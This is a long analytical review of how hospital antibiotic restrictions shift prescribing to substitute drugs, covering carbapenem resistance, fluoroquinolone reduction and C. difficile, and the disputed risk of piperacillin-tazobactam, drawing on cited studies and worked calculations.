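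The rise in *Pseudomonas* is harder to attribute to the restriction. Resistant bacteria move between hospitals with patients and staff, and a new strain could have arrived in 1996 by chance. In *Endemic carbapenem-resistant Acinetobacter species in Brooklyn*, Saurina, Oydna and colleagues collected bacteria from 15 hospitals in the neighbouring borough in November 1997. Only half of the *Acinetobacter*, another bacterium that causes problems in intensive care units, was susceptible to carbapenems. Genetic typing of 12 resistant isolates found four strains that were each present in more than one hospital. However, Van Schooneveld cites a survey of 22 institutions in which carbapenem resistance in *Pseudomonas* was significantly lower at those that restricted carbapenems. Imipenem probably did contribute to the 68.7% rise in Queens, but how much is unknown.

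### Squeezing at several sites

Four years later, three of the same investigators described their hospital's experience with "squeezing the resistance balloon at multiple sites" in *Nosocomial Antibiotic Resistance in Multiple Gram-Negative Species* (Rahal, Urban and Segal-Maurer, 2002). The paper covers *Klebsiella*, *Pseudomonas* and *Acinetobacter*, which, like other Gram-negative bacteria, have a second, outer membrane that keeps many drugs out. The investigators recommended tracking resistance trends in each problem species, changing the list of available drugs when needed, learning which resistance each drug tends to promote, educating staff and enforcing strict infection control. They added that preventing resistance may take different methods from controlling resistance that is already established.

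This programme is broader than the class restriction of 1996. The 2002 paper also weakens the case for a low weight on *Pseudomonas*. By then, a growing number of reports had documented how all three species became resistant to every available drug. Nearly all the Queens isolates were "susceptible to other agents" in 1996, but a restriction has to be judged over many years.

### Which classes drive the effect

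Peterson's review compared classes of hospital antibiotics by how much each promotes resistance to itself and to unrelated drugs. Aminoglycosides, an old class that includes gentamicin and amikacin, mostly select for resistance within their own class. Vancomycin seemed to have no effect on resistance to other classes. Peterson was more worried about the newer cephalosporins, which studies had linked to ESBL-producing bacteria, MRSA, resistant enterococci and *C. difficile*, and most worried about the fluoroquinolones.

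His case against fluoroquinolones offers another explanation for what happened in Queens. Imipenem enters *Pseudomonas* through a pore in the outer membrane called OprD. The bacterium also has pumps that expel drugs, and the controls for one of them affect the pore. Fluoroquinolones select for mutants in which that pump is overactive. These mutants also have fewer pores, so they resist imipenem even without having been exposed to it. A doctor who replaced a cephalosporin with ciprofloxacin could therefore have contributed to the resistance that was attributed to imipenem use.

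Peterson supports this with American surveillance data for ordinary wards from 1998 to 2003. Hospitals used on average only 5.9 daily doses of carbapenems per 1,000 patient-days, against 68.3 of fluoroquinolones, yet 12.4% of *Pseudomonas* was resistant to imipenem. He thought carbapenem use that low was unlikely to have produced so much resistance, based on a model by Austin and colleagues in which resistance generally follows once use exceeds about 15 to 25 daily doses per 1,000 people. That threshold was derived from whole communities, so applying it to hospital patient-days is questionable.

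A later restriction of ciprofloxacin at a teaching hospital gives his argument some support. Cook and co-workers tracked carbapenem resistance in *Pseudomonas* there before and after the change. They used an interrupted time series, which compares trends and not just two averages. Both the percentage and the rate of resistant isolates fell significantly after the restriction.

Still, the Queens hospital was not an average user of carbapenems. If all 500 beds were full, its imipenem use rose from about 7 to about 16 daily doses per 1,000 patient-days, and both figures would be higher if some beds were empty. The increase was enough to reach the bottom of Peterson's threshold range, so imipenem cannot be ruled out there by his own benchmark. Imipenem and ciprofloxacin may both have contributed. The difference matters when designing a restriction, because a hospital that tightened its rules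 on imipenem while doctors moved to ciprofloxacin would be restricting the wrong drug.

Peterson's recommendations contain the same difficulty. Where ESBL producers are common, he advises cutting newer cephalosporins and lists imipenem among the suitable replacements, with his highest rating for evidence. Where carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* is common, he advises cutting fluoroquinolones, carbapenems or both, on evidence he rates as moderate and drawn from expert opinion and descriptive studies. A hospital that followed the first piece of advice with imipenem alone might soon need the second. (He also lists piperacillin-tazobactam for the first problem, and generally prefers it.)

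Specialists also disagree about substitutes within the cephalosporin family. *Hospital-Based Strategies for Combating Resistance* recommends replacing third-generation drugs with fourth-generation ones such as cefepime. But Peterson cites a hospital where Bantar and colleagues had already tried cefepime against ESBL-producing *Klebsiella* and did not get the desired result.

### Successive shifts without a restriction

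Doctors may move to broader drugs even when nobody restricts the old ones. Once they fear that a cephalosporin will fail, they prescribe a carbapenem, and as resistance to carbapenems grows, they turn to colistin, a last-resort drug. Infection specialists call this the resistance spiral. Doctors in the Queens hospital faced so much resistant *Klebsiella* that they might have used more imipenem in 1996 without any new rule. Imipenem use rose 141% in the first year of the restriction, which makes the rule the more likely cause, but two years of data are too few to rule out an existing trend.

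In *Evolution of the Gram-Negative Antibiotic Resistance Spiral over Time*, Tóth, Buchholcz and colleagues (2021) looked for the spiral in monthly records from a 1,667-bed Hungarian hospital between October 2004 and December 2019. They used vector autoregression, which predicts each month's drug use and resistance from the earlier values of all the series. The method can show that a rise in one series regularly comes before a rise in another, but a third factor may cause both. They ran the analysis on five datasets that all began in 2004 and ended in successive years from 2015 to 2019.

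With the four main Gram-negative bacteria pooled, all five datasets showed the same chain of associations. Cephalosporin use was associated with cephalosporin resistance, cephalosporin resistance with more carbapenem use, carbapenem use with carbapenem resistance, and carbapenem resistance with more colistin use. The datasets share their first eleven years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

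The pattern broke up when Tóth and colleagues analysed the species separately. In *Acinetobacter*, the links from carbapenem use to resistance and from resistance to colistin held throughout. In *Pseudomonas*, carbapenem use was linked to carbapenem resistance only in the datasets ending in 2015 and 2016, and not at all in the model of the complete spiral. *Klebsiella* showed few links of any kind. The two species at the centre of the New York case were thus the least dependable in Hungary, where a few persistent strains of *Acinetobacter* may have taken the place that resistant *Klebsiella* could otherwise have filled. A hospital that copied the Queens restriction could not assume that the bulge would appear in *Pseudomonas*, and if it monitored only that species it might miss the bulge altogether. (Tóth and colleagues left out Gram-positive bacteria such as MRSA, because their models could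 handle only a limited number of series.)

Cephalosporin resistance in *E. coli* was associated with rising carbapenem use in the earlier datasets, but not in later ones. Tóth and colleagues suggest that doctors first chose carbapenems because they feared resistant *E. coli*, then kept using them out of habit. If they are right, prescribing may not return to its earlier pattern when a restriction is lifted, because some doctors will keep using the replacement.

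## Fluoroquinolone reduction: more cephalosporins, yet fewer C. difficile infections

The hospital in Queens cut cephalosporins and ended up using more imipenem. Two decades later, many American hospitals were cutting fluoroquinolones, and the obvious replacement was a cephalosporin. In a very large study of this substitution, *C. difficile* infections fell by 44% while cephalosporin use rose. A drop this large is surprising, because reviews usually place both classes among the riskiest for *C. difficile*.

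HCA Healthcare, which runs more than 180 hospitals, began to target unnecessary fluoroquinolone prescribing in 2018. It was worried about resistance, *C. difficile* and the drugs' toxicity, which includes damage to tendons and nerves. In *Effect of Reduced Fluoroquinolone Use on Cephalosporin Use*, Wren, Cowper and colleagues (2022) followed 159 of its hospitals from mid-2018 to mid-2021. Fluoroquinolone use fell by 1.18 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month, mostly because doctors prescribed less levofloxacin. Use of third- and fourth-generation cephalosporins rose by 1.70 a month, mostly ceftriaxone. *C. difficile* infections fell from 26.5 to 14.9 per 10,000 patient-days.

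### How much of the cephalosporin rise was substitution

Over 36 months, those slopes add up to about 42 fewer days of fluoroquinolones and 61 more days of cephalosporins per 1,000 patient-days. Even if every lost fluoroquinolone day became a cephalosporin day (a diversion share of 100%), substitution would explain only 42 of the 61 extra days (69%), and the other 19 must have had another cause.

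The true remainder is probably larger, because the two changes were concentrated in different illnesses, and avoiding a fluoroquinolone for one illness does not create a need for ceftriaxone in another. Fluoroquinolone use fell most for urinary infections, while ceftriaxone use more than tripled for sepsis and empiric treatment and doubled for pneumonia.

Much of the excess seems to be due to the pandemic, which began about 20 months into the study. Doctors often gave antibiotics to patients with COVID-19 in case they also had bacterial pneumonia, and Wren and colleagues report that the use of antibiotics, especially cephalosporins, rose with each wave.

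The pandemic could also have reduced *C. difficile* infections, because hospitals isolated more patients and tightened infection control, and fewer people sought care. Wren and colleagues fitted one straight line to the whole period, so their estimated fall of 0.37 infections per 10,000 patient-days a month combines the months before the pandemic with the months during it. Fitting a separate slope to each period would have helped, but a comparison group of hospitals that weren't trying to reduce fluoroquinolone use would have helped more, since HCA was also working on other antibiotic classes at the time.

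### Which infections the study counted

The study counted *C. difficile* only in patients who received a fluoroquinolone or a broad cephalosporin during the same admission. This restriction can distort the trend in two ways.

First, the mix of patients changed. If the pandemic brought in many patients who received a day or two of ceftriaxone and had little risk of colitis, they would lower the infection rate without anyone being safer. This could easily explain some of the fall, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the study would have needed 78% more patient-days, with no infections in the added days.

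Second, the study missed some replacements. It left out patients who received piperacillin-tazobactam instead of levofloxacin and no cephalosporin, so it did not count any C. difficile infections they developed. The evidence on this drug's risk is conflicting. Wren and colleagues did not measure the use of carbapenems, penicillins or clindamycin either. They argue that these matter less because fluoroquinolones and cephalosporins are among the drugs HCA uses most, which is reasonable but untested. The count also missed infections in other patients on the ward and in people readmitted after an earlier course.

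More ceftriaxone use should also select for ESBL-producing bacteria, but the published results do not give the share of all *E. coli* that produce an ESBL, which is the figure needed to check this. The share of *E. coli* resistant to ceftriaxone stayed at 4%, while resistance to levofloxacin fell from 21% to 19%. However, the study reports ESBL-producing *E. coli* as a separate group, and the low 4% figure suggests that the main group excludes them. If it does, a strain that acquired an ESBL would have moved to the other group without raising the 4%.

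So the HCA study is good evidence that a large health system can use more cephalosporins while recorded *C. difficile* infections fall, but it only weakly supports the claim that the change in drugs caused the fall.

### A restriction on two high-risk units

A smaller study examined a stricter intervention at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. In July 2016 the hospital began requiring approval for fluoroquinolones in a 24-bed intensive care unit and a 32-bed transplant ward. *Evaluation of a successful fluoroquinolone restriction intervention among high-risk patients* (Tischendorf, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) compared the two years before the rule with the two years after. The table gives days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days.

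| Drug or group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoroquinolones | 111.6 | 19.8 | −91.8 |
| Third-generation cephalosporins | 88.1 | 109.0 | +20.9 |
| Aminoglycosides | 3.2 | 4.8 | +1.6 |
| Carbapenems | 40.4 | 46.3 | +5.9 |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 134.8 | 199.6 | +64.8 |
| Fourth-generation cephalosporins | 109.1 | 37.6 | −71.5 |
| All antimicrobials | 1,664 | 1,543 | −121 |

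The rise in carbapenem use could be due to chance. The last two drug groups in the table, fourth-generation cephalosporins and piperacillin-tazobactam, treat many of the same serious infections. Use of one fell by about as much as use of the other rose, so doctors may have swapped one for the other for reasons unrelated to fluoroquinolones. In that case, third-generation cephalosporins replaced at most 23% of the lost days of fluoroquinolone treatment, and aminoglycosides replaced under 2%.

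Many of the lost days may have had no replacement, since total use fell by more than fluoroquinolone use did. Interviews with staff suggest this was because some doctors had believed they needed two drugs against *Pseudomonas* before the laboratory identified the cause of an infection. When the second drug was a fluoroquinolone, they could drop it and continue the first. This is the best kind of diversion, provided the second drug was unnecessary. Length of stay and readmissions did not get worse. Deaths in hospital rose from 7.7% to 8.4% of patients. Chance could explain the difference, but the result does not establish that the reduction was safe.

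*C. difficile* infections fell from an average of 22.2 to 11.8 per 10,000 patient-days, but the rate had already been falling before the restriction began. In the time-series model that Tischendorf and colleagues fitted, the rate started at 29.4 and dropped by 0.7 every month, which would have taken it to about 12.6 by the time the restriction began. It then dropped by a further 3.4, which was not statistically significant, and stayed nearly flat afterwards.

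A rate that kept falling by 0.7 a month would have reached zero after a year and a half, so the flattening does not show that the restriction did harm. The restriction may still have reduced infections, even though the drop was not statistically significant. A step of 3.4 from 12.6 is a cut of about a quarter, and the two units, with 56 beds between them, had too few infections to measure an effect of that size. The hospital was also changing its cleaning, isolation rules and testing criteria. In October 2016, for example, it introduced an alert against testing patients who had no symptoms or were taking laxatives, which lowers the count even if just as many patients are ill.

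### Infections after discharge

Hospitals can easily miss a C. difficile infection that starts at home. An antibiotic can disturb the gut for weeks after the course ends, and the course may continue after the patient leaves. The Wisconsin rule did not cover discharge prescriptions. CIDRAP's *Fluoroquinolone stewardship may end at hospital door* (2019) describes a study of pneumonia and urinary infections at 48 Michigan hospitals, nearly a third of which had programmes aimed at inpatient fluoroquinolone use. Those programmes reduced use on the wards, but many patients still went home with a fluoroquinolone.

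Jones, Wiley and colleagues (2021), in *Reductions in Postdischarge Clostridioides difficile Infection*, counted infections both in hospital and after discharge. In August 2019, four hospitals removed the stand-alone order for a fluoroquinolone from their prescribing software. Doctors who wanted one then had to use an order set, a menu arranged by illness that listed other antibiotics first, but they did not have to telephone for approval.

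Fluoroquinolone use was already falling by 2% a month, and it dropped immediately by a further 21%. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics rose by 5%, which could have been due to chance. The rate of C. difficile infections that began in hospital hardly changed. Infections within 12 weeks of discharge had been rising by 0.4% a month but began to fall by 3% a month, a total fall of about a third over the 13 months of follow-up. Over the whole study, there were 1,009 infections after discharge and 683 in hospital, so an evaluation that stopped at discharge would have missed most of the infections and all of the apparent benefit.

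The pandemic is a problem here too, because it covered the last seven of those 13 months. Jones and colleagues counted a discharged patient's infection only if the same health system recorded a positive test, and people avoiding hospitals in 2020 may not have come back for one. Adjusting for how ill patients were, or giving the pandemic its own starting point in the model, produced similar estimates with wider margins of error.

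### Why the strain matters

Cephalosporins and fluoroquinolones both disturb the gut, but replacing fluoroquinolones with cephalosporins might still reduce *C. difficile* infections. The most convincing explanation is that the effect depends on the local strain. Ribotype 027, one of the strains distinguished by a kind of DNA fingerprint, caused large outbreaks in North America and Europe from the early 2000s. It is usually resistant to fluoroquinolones, while many other strains are susceptible. A fluoroquinolone therefore removes competitors of ribotype 027, including other *C. difficile*, and leaves 027 to spread. A cephalosporin gives 027 no such advantage over other strains, because practically all *C. difficile* resists most cephalosporins.

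This changes the sum in the model. Let *g* be the *C. difficile* harm that a course of fluoroquinolone does to others by disturbing the gut, *p* the share of local *C. difficile* that is resistant to fluoroquinolones, and *k* the extra harm the course would do if all of it were resistant. The harm of a course is then

*a* = *g* + *p* × *k*

and a move to cephalosporins, with harm *r*, reduces *C. difficile* when *p* is greater than (*r* − *g*)/*k*. Take invented values of 2 for *g*, 6 for *k* and 4 for *r*, so that cephalosporins are twice as bad for the gut. The threshold is a third. If 70% of local strains are resistant, moving 100 courses to cephalosporins saves 220 units of harm. At 10%, the same move adds 140.

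Some evidence suggests that *g* is small for at least one drug in the class. In *A randomized phase 1 study investigating gut microbiome changes*, healthy volunteers aged 18 to 40 took either moxifloxacin or oral vancomycin for ten days, and moxifloxacin caused little change in their gut bacteria. Old and sick patients may react differently.

The English data are the strongest support for the strain explanation. *C. difficile* infections in England fell by roughly 80% after 2006. From 2007, national policy was for hospitals to avoid cephalosporins and clindamycin, use fewer fluoroquinolones and improve infection control, all at the same time. Use of both fluoroquinolones and cephalosporins correlated almost perfectly with the national infection rate, so the correlations cannot show which drug class mattered.

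In *Effects of control interventions on Clostridium difficile infection in England* (2017), Dingle, Didelot and colleagues sequenced the bacteria to separate the effect of using fewer fluoroquinolones from the effects of using fewer cephalosporins and keeping wards cleaner. They reasoned that fewer cephalosporins or cleaner wards should reduce infections with every strain, whereas fewer fluoroquinolones should mainly reduce infections with fluoroquinolone-resistant strains. In Oxfordshire, infections with resistant strains fell by 48% a year, and their share of all cases fell from about 67% in September 2006 to about 3% in February 2013. Infections with susceptible strains did not change. Less extensive data from Leeds gave much the same result.

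Dingle and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that better cleaning hit ribotype 027 hardest because it spreads more easily than other strains. First, resistant infections declined in four genetically distinct types, and it would be odd for all four to share some other weakness. Second, they looked at cases that closely matched an earlier patient's strain, the kind infection control ought to prevent. Among resistant strains, matched cases with a hospital contact fell by 79% a year, and those without one fell by 55%. Among susceptible strains, neither group clearly fell.

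The English data are not a direct test of substitution, because cephalosporin use fell there as well. Susceptible strains may have been replacing 027 while the cut in cephalosporins limited their spread. Susceptible infections did increase in three of the five types that had both resistant and susceptible members. So even if the large cut appeared to have no effect on susceptible strains, a rise in cephalosporin use could still help them spread.

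*Impact of Reduced Fluoroquinolone Use on Clostridioides difficile Infections* (Redmond, Silva and colleagues, 2019) followed the hospital and nursing facility of a Veterans Affairs medical centre in Cleveland from 2009 to 2018. Fluoroquinolone use fell by 43% overall. In the hospital, cephalosporin use rose from 53 to 76 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, but it fluctuated too much to show a steady trend. *C. difficile* infections roughly halved, and the share caused by ribotype 027 dropped from 70% to 10%. Of the 027 samples, 95% were resistant to fluoroquinolones, compared with 6% of the others.

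Those percentages imply that infections with strains other than 027 may have risen by more than 40%, even as total infections halved. Out of every 100 infections at the start, about 70 were 027 and 30 were other strains. By the end there were 48 infections for every original 100, about 5 of them 027 and 43 other strains. Such a rise would be expected if the extra cephalosporins did some harm, but also if other strains merely replaced 027. The rise itself is uncertain because the laboratory typed only about 20 samples a year. Any increase in other strains was smaller than the fall in 027 infections.

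A Czech university hospital saw a similar split. *Effect of Restriction of Fluoroquinolone Antibiotics on Clostridioides difficile Infections* (Vaverková, Kracík and colleagues, 2021) reports that fluoroquinolone use fell by 67% between 2014 and 2018 as the hospital required approval for more of these drugs. The hospital did not routinely test *C. difficile* for fluoroquinolone resistance, but it recorded a gene deletion typical of ribotype 027 and its close relatives.

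| Year | All cases | With the deletion | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 186 | 90 | 96 |
| 2015 | 233 | 100 | 133 |
| 2016 | 175 | 75 | 100 |
| 2017 | 139 | 55 | 84 |
| 2018 | 139 | 32 | 107 |

Cases with the deletion fell by almost two-thirds, while the rest went up and down without a trend. The hospital's infection rate fell by 23% over the period, but the national rate had fallen by about 26% by 2017, so the restriction may have contributed less to the hospital's decline than Vaverková and colleagues suggest.

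Use of penicillins, carbapenems and clindamycin also fell at the Cleveland hospital, and a cleaning programme began there in 2011, so the drop in *C. difficile* infections may have had other causes. Redmond and colleagues also describe a trauma centre where Hecker's team found a similar cut in fluoroquinolones but no fall in *C. difficile* infections or in the share caused by the 027 strain. Redmond and colleagues suggest that the trauma centre kept receiving patients from hospitals that had not reduced their fluoroquinolone use, and that it had fewer infections to prevent. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested much.

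The strain explanation probably accounts for a good part of the English decline. For HCA it is only a guess, because Wren and colleagues had no data on strains, and 027 may already have been declining in American hospitals by 2018. If it was, replacing fluoroquinolones with cephalosporins would have prevented fewer infections than it would have ten years earlier, and other causes must explain more of the fall.

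A hospital that has got rid of 027 can't assume it is safe to use more fluoroquinolone, because *p* itself depends on how much doctors use. In Oxford and Leeds, hospital use rose again after 2010 and the resistant strains did not return, but the extra courses may have gone to patients at lower risk, such as people having chemotherapy. *C. difficile* has since become more common in England for other or unknown reasons. *Factors driving increases in Clostridioides difficile infection rates in England* (Whiteley, Charlett and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise since 2021 whose causes were unclear when the study began.

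### The FIRST trial

Redmond and colleagues called for randomised trials, and the Wisconsin group had already started one. The Fluoroquinolone Restriction for the Prevention of *C. difficile* Infection Trial (FIRST) applied the pilot's approval rule in intensive care units elsewhere. The registry text, as copied by MedPath, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually adopts the rule, at a randomly assigned time. Units that have not yet adopted it serve as controls for those that have, which would address much of the confounding in the studies above.

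As of October 2026, FIRST appears to have no published result on infections. DecenTrialz's *FQ restriction for the prevention of CDI*, another copy of the registry entry, gives an end date of May 2024 and 5,871 patients. It classes the study as observational, so the randomisation may have been dropped. The copy on Syfrah lists seven sites and only one related publication, the protocol.

*Implementation strategy modifications* (Parmasad, Solomon and colleagues, April 2026) reports that four of the sites introduced the rule and all four got it working, with hundreds of adjustments to training, software and local routines. When a doctor ordered a fluoroquinolone for an unapproved reason, an alert offered other drugs on the same screen, so whoever wrote that list influenced the diversion shares. Some sites began to track the use of alternative antibiotics as well. One community hospital applied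 the rule to every ward, because patients kept moving between intensive care and wards where fluoroquinolones would have remained unrestricted.

The pandemic will complicate any result from FIRST, as it did for HCA and the order sets. Parmasad and colleagues collected data from January 2020 to December 2021, and one of the four hospitals, a rural one, had to suspend the work for six months while it ran at surge capacity.

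## Piperacillin-tazobactam as replacement drug and as missing drug

When a hospital discourages both cephalosporins and fluoroquinolones, its doctors have few broad-spectrum drugs left for a patient whose infection the laboratory hasn't yet identified. Piperacillin-tazobactam is often the easiest of these to order, and many specialists believed that it rarely led to *C. difficile* infection. Some newer studies rank it among the riskier drugs, so hospitals may have moved patients to it because they underestimated its risk. American hospitals ran short of it around 2015, which gave researchers an unusual opportunity to see what doctors prescribe when they can't get the drug and to study whether patients do better without it.

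### Why the drug looked safe

Most antibiotics that disturb the gut do little to *C. difficile* itself, but piperacillin-tazobactam can stop it growing. Kundrapu, Sunkesula and colleagues (2016), in *Do piperacillin/tazobactam and other antibiotics with inhibitory activity against Clostridium difficile*, report that it stopped a ribotype 027 strain at 2 micrograms per millilitre, while ceftriaxone needed 32, ciprofloxacin 128 and clindamycin more than 256. Piperacillin-tazobactam also reaches the bowel in bile, so the team asked whether enough gets there to protect a patient during treatment.

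Researchers tested 250 patients without symptoms for *C. difficile* at the veterans' hospital in Cleveland. One of the 36 patients on piperacillin-tazobactam (3%) carried it, compared with 19% of patients on drugs that barely affect the bacterium and 22% of those who had finished an antibiotic in the previous 90 days. The team also added *C. difficile* to stool samples in the laboratory. It failed to grow in 20 of 28 samples from patients on piperacillin-tazobactam and in 3 of 11 from patients on the drugs that barely affect it. Stool still stopped the growth after the team filtered out the bacteria, so the cause was probably the antibiotic rather than surviving gut bacteria.

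The protection seems to end when treatment does. Only 30% of samples taken in the days after treatment stopped *C. difficile* from growing. Six of 14 carriers who had recently finished antibiotics had taken piperacillin-tazobactam, on average about a week earlier. Kundrapu and colleagues therefore suggest that the drug may suppress *C. difficile* during treatment and favour it afterwards, while the gut bacteria recover. Even the evidence for suppression during treatment rests on finding one carrier among 36 patients, and a few more carriers would have changed the result.

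Hospital studies also favoured piperacillin-tazobactam over third-generation cephalosporins. Kundrapu and colleagues cite two in which *C. difficile* infections fell after the switch, and two others in which ESBL producers or resistant enterococci declined. In each case, piperacillin-tazobactam use rose as cephalosporin use fell, so the results may show only that cephalosporins were worse. That is enough to justify the same switch elsewhere, but not to decide whether piperacillin-tazobactam needs a penalty of its own.

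Hospitals across Britain cut their use of cephalosporins and fluoroquinolones to control *C. difficile*. Livermore, Hope and colleagues (2013) report in *Declining cephalosporin and fluoroquinolone non-susceptibility among bloodstream Enterobacteriaceae from the UK* that combinations of a penicillin and a β-lactamase inhibitor, such as piperacillin-tazobactam and amoxicillin-clavulanate, largely replaced them. Resistance to cephalosporins and quinolones in *E. coli* and *Klebsiella* from bloodstream infections had been rising since 2001, but it levelled off or fell from around the middle of the decade. Data from continental Europe showed no such change. The policy against *C. difficile* thus seems to have also reduced resistance, a harm it didn't penalise.

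Livermore and colleagues worried about which kind of resistance would increase next. The combinations have some effect on ESBL producers but none on bacteria that make carbapenemases, enzymes that destroy carbapenems, so heavy use could favour those bacteria. A later review, *Antimicrobial resistance among Gram-negative agents of bacteraemia in the UK and Ireland*, covers the older kinds of resistance up to 2019. Their rates began to rise again only towards the end of the period, mainly in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, and were still below 20%.

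### Newer estimates from Israel and the United States

*Antibiotic Use and the Risk of Hospital-Onset Clostridioides Difficile Infection* (Gilboa, Regev-Yochay and colleagues, 2025) examined 33,756 hospital stays on the internal medicine wards of Sheba Medical Center in Israel. The patients had a median age of 78, and 114 of the stays led to a *C. difficile* infection. Patients counted as exposed to a drug from the first dose onward. The table gives hazard ratios with their 95% intervals. Each ratio compares the daily risk of infection with and without exposure to the drug. The last column counts only infections in which the laboratory also found *C. difficile* toxin.

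| Drug or group | Main definition | Toxin found |
|---|---|---|
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 2.18 (1.41–3.36) | 1.40 (0.58–3.38) |
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate | 1.72 (1.12–2.64) | 2.15 (1.05–4.43) |
| Carbapenems | 1.27 (0.72–2.26) | 0.88 (0.26–2.93) |
| Third- and fourth-generation cephalosporins | 1.13 (0.75–1.69) | 1.06 (0.48–2.34) |
| Quinolones | 0.88 (0.55–1.41) | 1.08 (0.45–2.58) |
| Clindamycin | 0.56 (0.14–2.32) | 0.88 (0.13–6.09) |

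On the main definition, this nearly reverses the traditional ranking. The drug that hospitals had used as a safe replacement has the highest figure and clindamycin has the lowest, though few patients took clindamycin and its interval is very wide. Gilboa and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Webb and co-workers, which found that piperacillin-tazobactam multiplied the odds of infection within 60 days by 5.1.

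Doctors may give piperacillin-tazobactam to sicker patients, who would have caught *C. difficile* more often on any drug. Gilboa and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic disease, dependence on nursing care and a few other factors, but not for how ill the patient was on the day or for other antibiotics. At Sheba, 38% of stays involved a broad cephalosporin and 17% involved piperacillin-tazobactam, and in 44% the patient received at least two different antibiotics. Piperacillin-tazobactam was probably often the second choice, after ceftriaxone had failed. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of drug may still have depended on the patient's condition.

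Severity of illness is unlikely to explain everything, though. Carbapenems also go to very ill patients, and their hazard ratio was only 1.27. Amoxicillin-clavulanate mostly treats milder infections, yet its hazard ratio was nearly as high as piperacillin-tazobactam's. It also ranked second to clindamycin in the large 2026 comparison of outpatients over 65. Penicillins combined with a beta-lactamase inhibitor may therefore carry a risk that severity doesn't explain.

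There is a different reason for doubt in the last column. Under the main definition, a patient with diarrhoea could count as infected if tests found *C. difficile* genes and an enzyme that the bacterium makes whether or not it produces toxin. A carrier with harmless diarrhoea from an antibiotic can meet that definition. When the team required toxin, the figure for piperacillin-tazobactam dropped to 1.40, and a figure that size could be due to chance. Few infections met this stricter definition, so the interval is wide and still includes 2.18.

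Estimates can change even within one research group. Gilboa, Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied 2,524 carriers at the same hospital and concluded, as their title states, that *Antibiotic Treatment During Hospitalization Is a Major Risk Factor*. In the 2025 paper, antibiotics were associated with almost no added risk among carriers (hazard ratio 1.07), perhaps because carriers' risk was already about 27 times that of other patients. The 2023 study included haematology wards and used a different statistical model.

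In *Impact of empiric antibiotics on risk of Clostridioides difficile*, Pappas, Herzig and colleagues (2025) adjusted more carefully for how ill patients were. They used records of about 91,000 patients admitted to HCA hospitals with COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic. For each drug, they estimated how likely a patient was to receive it on a given day, based on that day's temperature, blood pressure, white-cell count and other readings. They excluded days when the choice was nearly certain either way, and compared *C. difficile* infections after similar days with and without the drug. A second model predicted the infections, and the method gives the right answer if either model is right.

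Piperacillin-tazobactam multiplied the risk by 2.24, almost exactly the Israeli figure. But only 128 patients in the study developed an infection, and the interval (0.78 to 6.43) includes everything from a modest reduction in risk to a very large increase. Cefepime, a fourth-generation cephalosporin, multiplied the risk by 4.62 and intravenous vancomycin by 7.13. Chance is unlikely to explain either of these two results.

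The vancomycin figure makes the others harder to trust. Little intravenous vancomycin reaches the bowel (Kundrapu and colleagues left it off their list of drugs active against *C. difficile* for that reason), so a sevenfold effect is hard to believe. Gilboa and colleagues found a hazard ratio of only 1.20. The simplest explanation is that doctors give vancomycin to patients who look dangerously ill, and that the daily readings don't capture everything doctors see. Pappas and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to raise both the chance of receiving vancomycin and the risk of infection 13.6-fold to explain the whole effect. A weaker factor could explain much of it, and much of the effects found for cefepime and piperacillin-tazobactam.

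Pappas and colleagues compared each drug with whatever the doctor would have given instead, so these figures can't be used to rank the drugs. Azithromycin, for example, appeared to cut the risk by 83%, but the effect vanished when they compared it with no antibiotic. They suggest that doctors who chose azithromycin were avoiding a riskier drug, such as a fluoroquinolone. A drug can look protective because of the drug it replaced, and it would lose that advantage in a hospital where fluoroquinolones were already rare.

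### When the estimate behind a penalty changes

A penalty on cephalosporins helps only if the replacements do less harm, and estimates disagree on whether piperacillin-tazobactam does. Suppose about 3 in every 1,000 inpatients who receive neither drug develop *C. difficile* infection, which is roughly the overall rate at Sheba. On Gilboa and colleagues' main figures, moving 1,000 patients from cephalosporins to piperacillin-tazobactam adds about three infections, and on the toxin figures it adds at most one. If the older view is right, the same move prevents infections. All three results assume the same restriction, diversion shares and behaviour by doctors.

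Some of the change in the estimates may be real. Fluoroquinolones do less damage where ribotype 027 has disappeared, so piperacillin-tazobactam can rise in the risk ranking without becoming more dangerous. Restrictions can also distort the evidence used to support them. If a hospital allows cephalosporins only in short courses for low-risk patients, they will look safer in its records, while the replacement drug will be used for the difficult cases. Gilboa and colleagues mention stewardship and local prescribing as possible reasons why the drugs traditionally blamed looked harmless at Sheba.

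They conclude that restricting combinations of a penicillin and an inhibitor may reduce *C. difficile* infections. Some hospitals now aim stewardship at piperacillin-tazobactam, partly because of resistance, as in *An evaluation of piperacillin-tazobactam antimicrobial stewardship intervention and association with β-lactam susceptibility*. But restricting it would move many patients to cefepime or a carbapenem, and published estimates disagree on whether those are better or worse. The shortage offers more direct evidence because who received the drug depended much more on supply than on the patient's condition.

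### What doctors prescribed when the drug ran out

*The Effect of a Piperacillin/Tazobactam Shortage on Antimicrobial Prescribing* (2017), by Gross and colleagues, covers 88 American hospitals that ran short of the drug between July 2014 and June 2016. In 72 of them, doctors increased their use of antibiotics with a reputation for causing *C. difficile* infection. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the epidemiology of healthcare-associated infections*, these included carbapenems and later-generation cephalosporins.

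The shortage multiplied the risk of hospital-onset infection by 1.03 (interval 0.85 to 1.26). For hospitals that also shifted to high-risk drugs, the figure was 1.30 (1.03 to 1.64). Most likely 1.03 describes a shortage without a shift, and 1.30 compares hospitals that shifted with hospitals that didn't. If the hospitals were of similar size, the two figures cannot both be simple before-and-after changes, because a 30% rise in 72 of 88 hospitals would lift the total by more than 3% even if the other 16 had no infections. If 1.30 does compare the two groups, hospitals that shifted may also have differed in other ways, such as having weaker stewardship or less thorough cleaning.

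Still, there was no sign that infections fell when the drug became unavailable. If piperacillin-tazobactam were as risky as the main Israeli estimate suggests, and if it had been used as much as at Sheba and replaced by cephalosporins, removing it should have cut infections by about 15%. A fall of that size is right at the edge of Gross and colleagues' first interval, and the second result is in the opposite direction. So the drug is probably not much worse than the drugs that replaced it, whatever its risk compared with no antibiotic.

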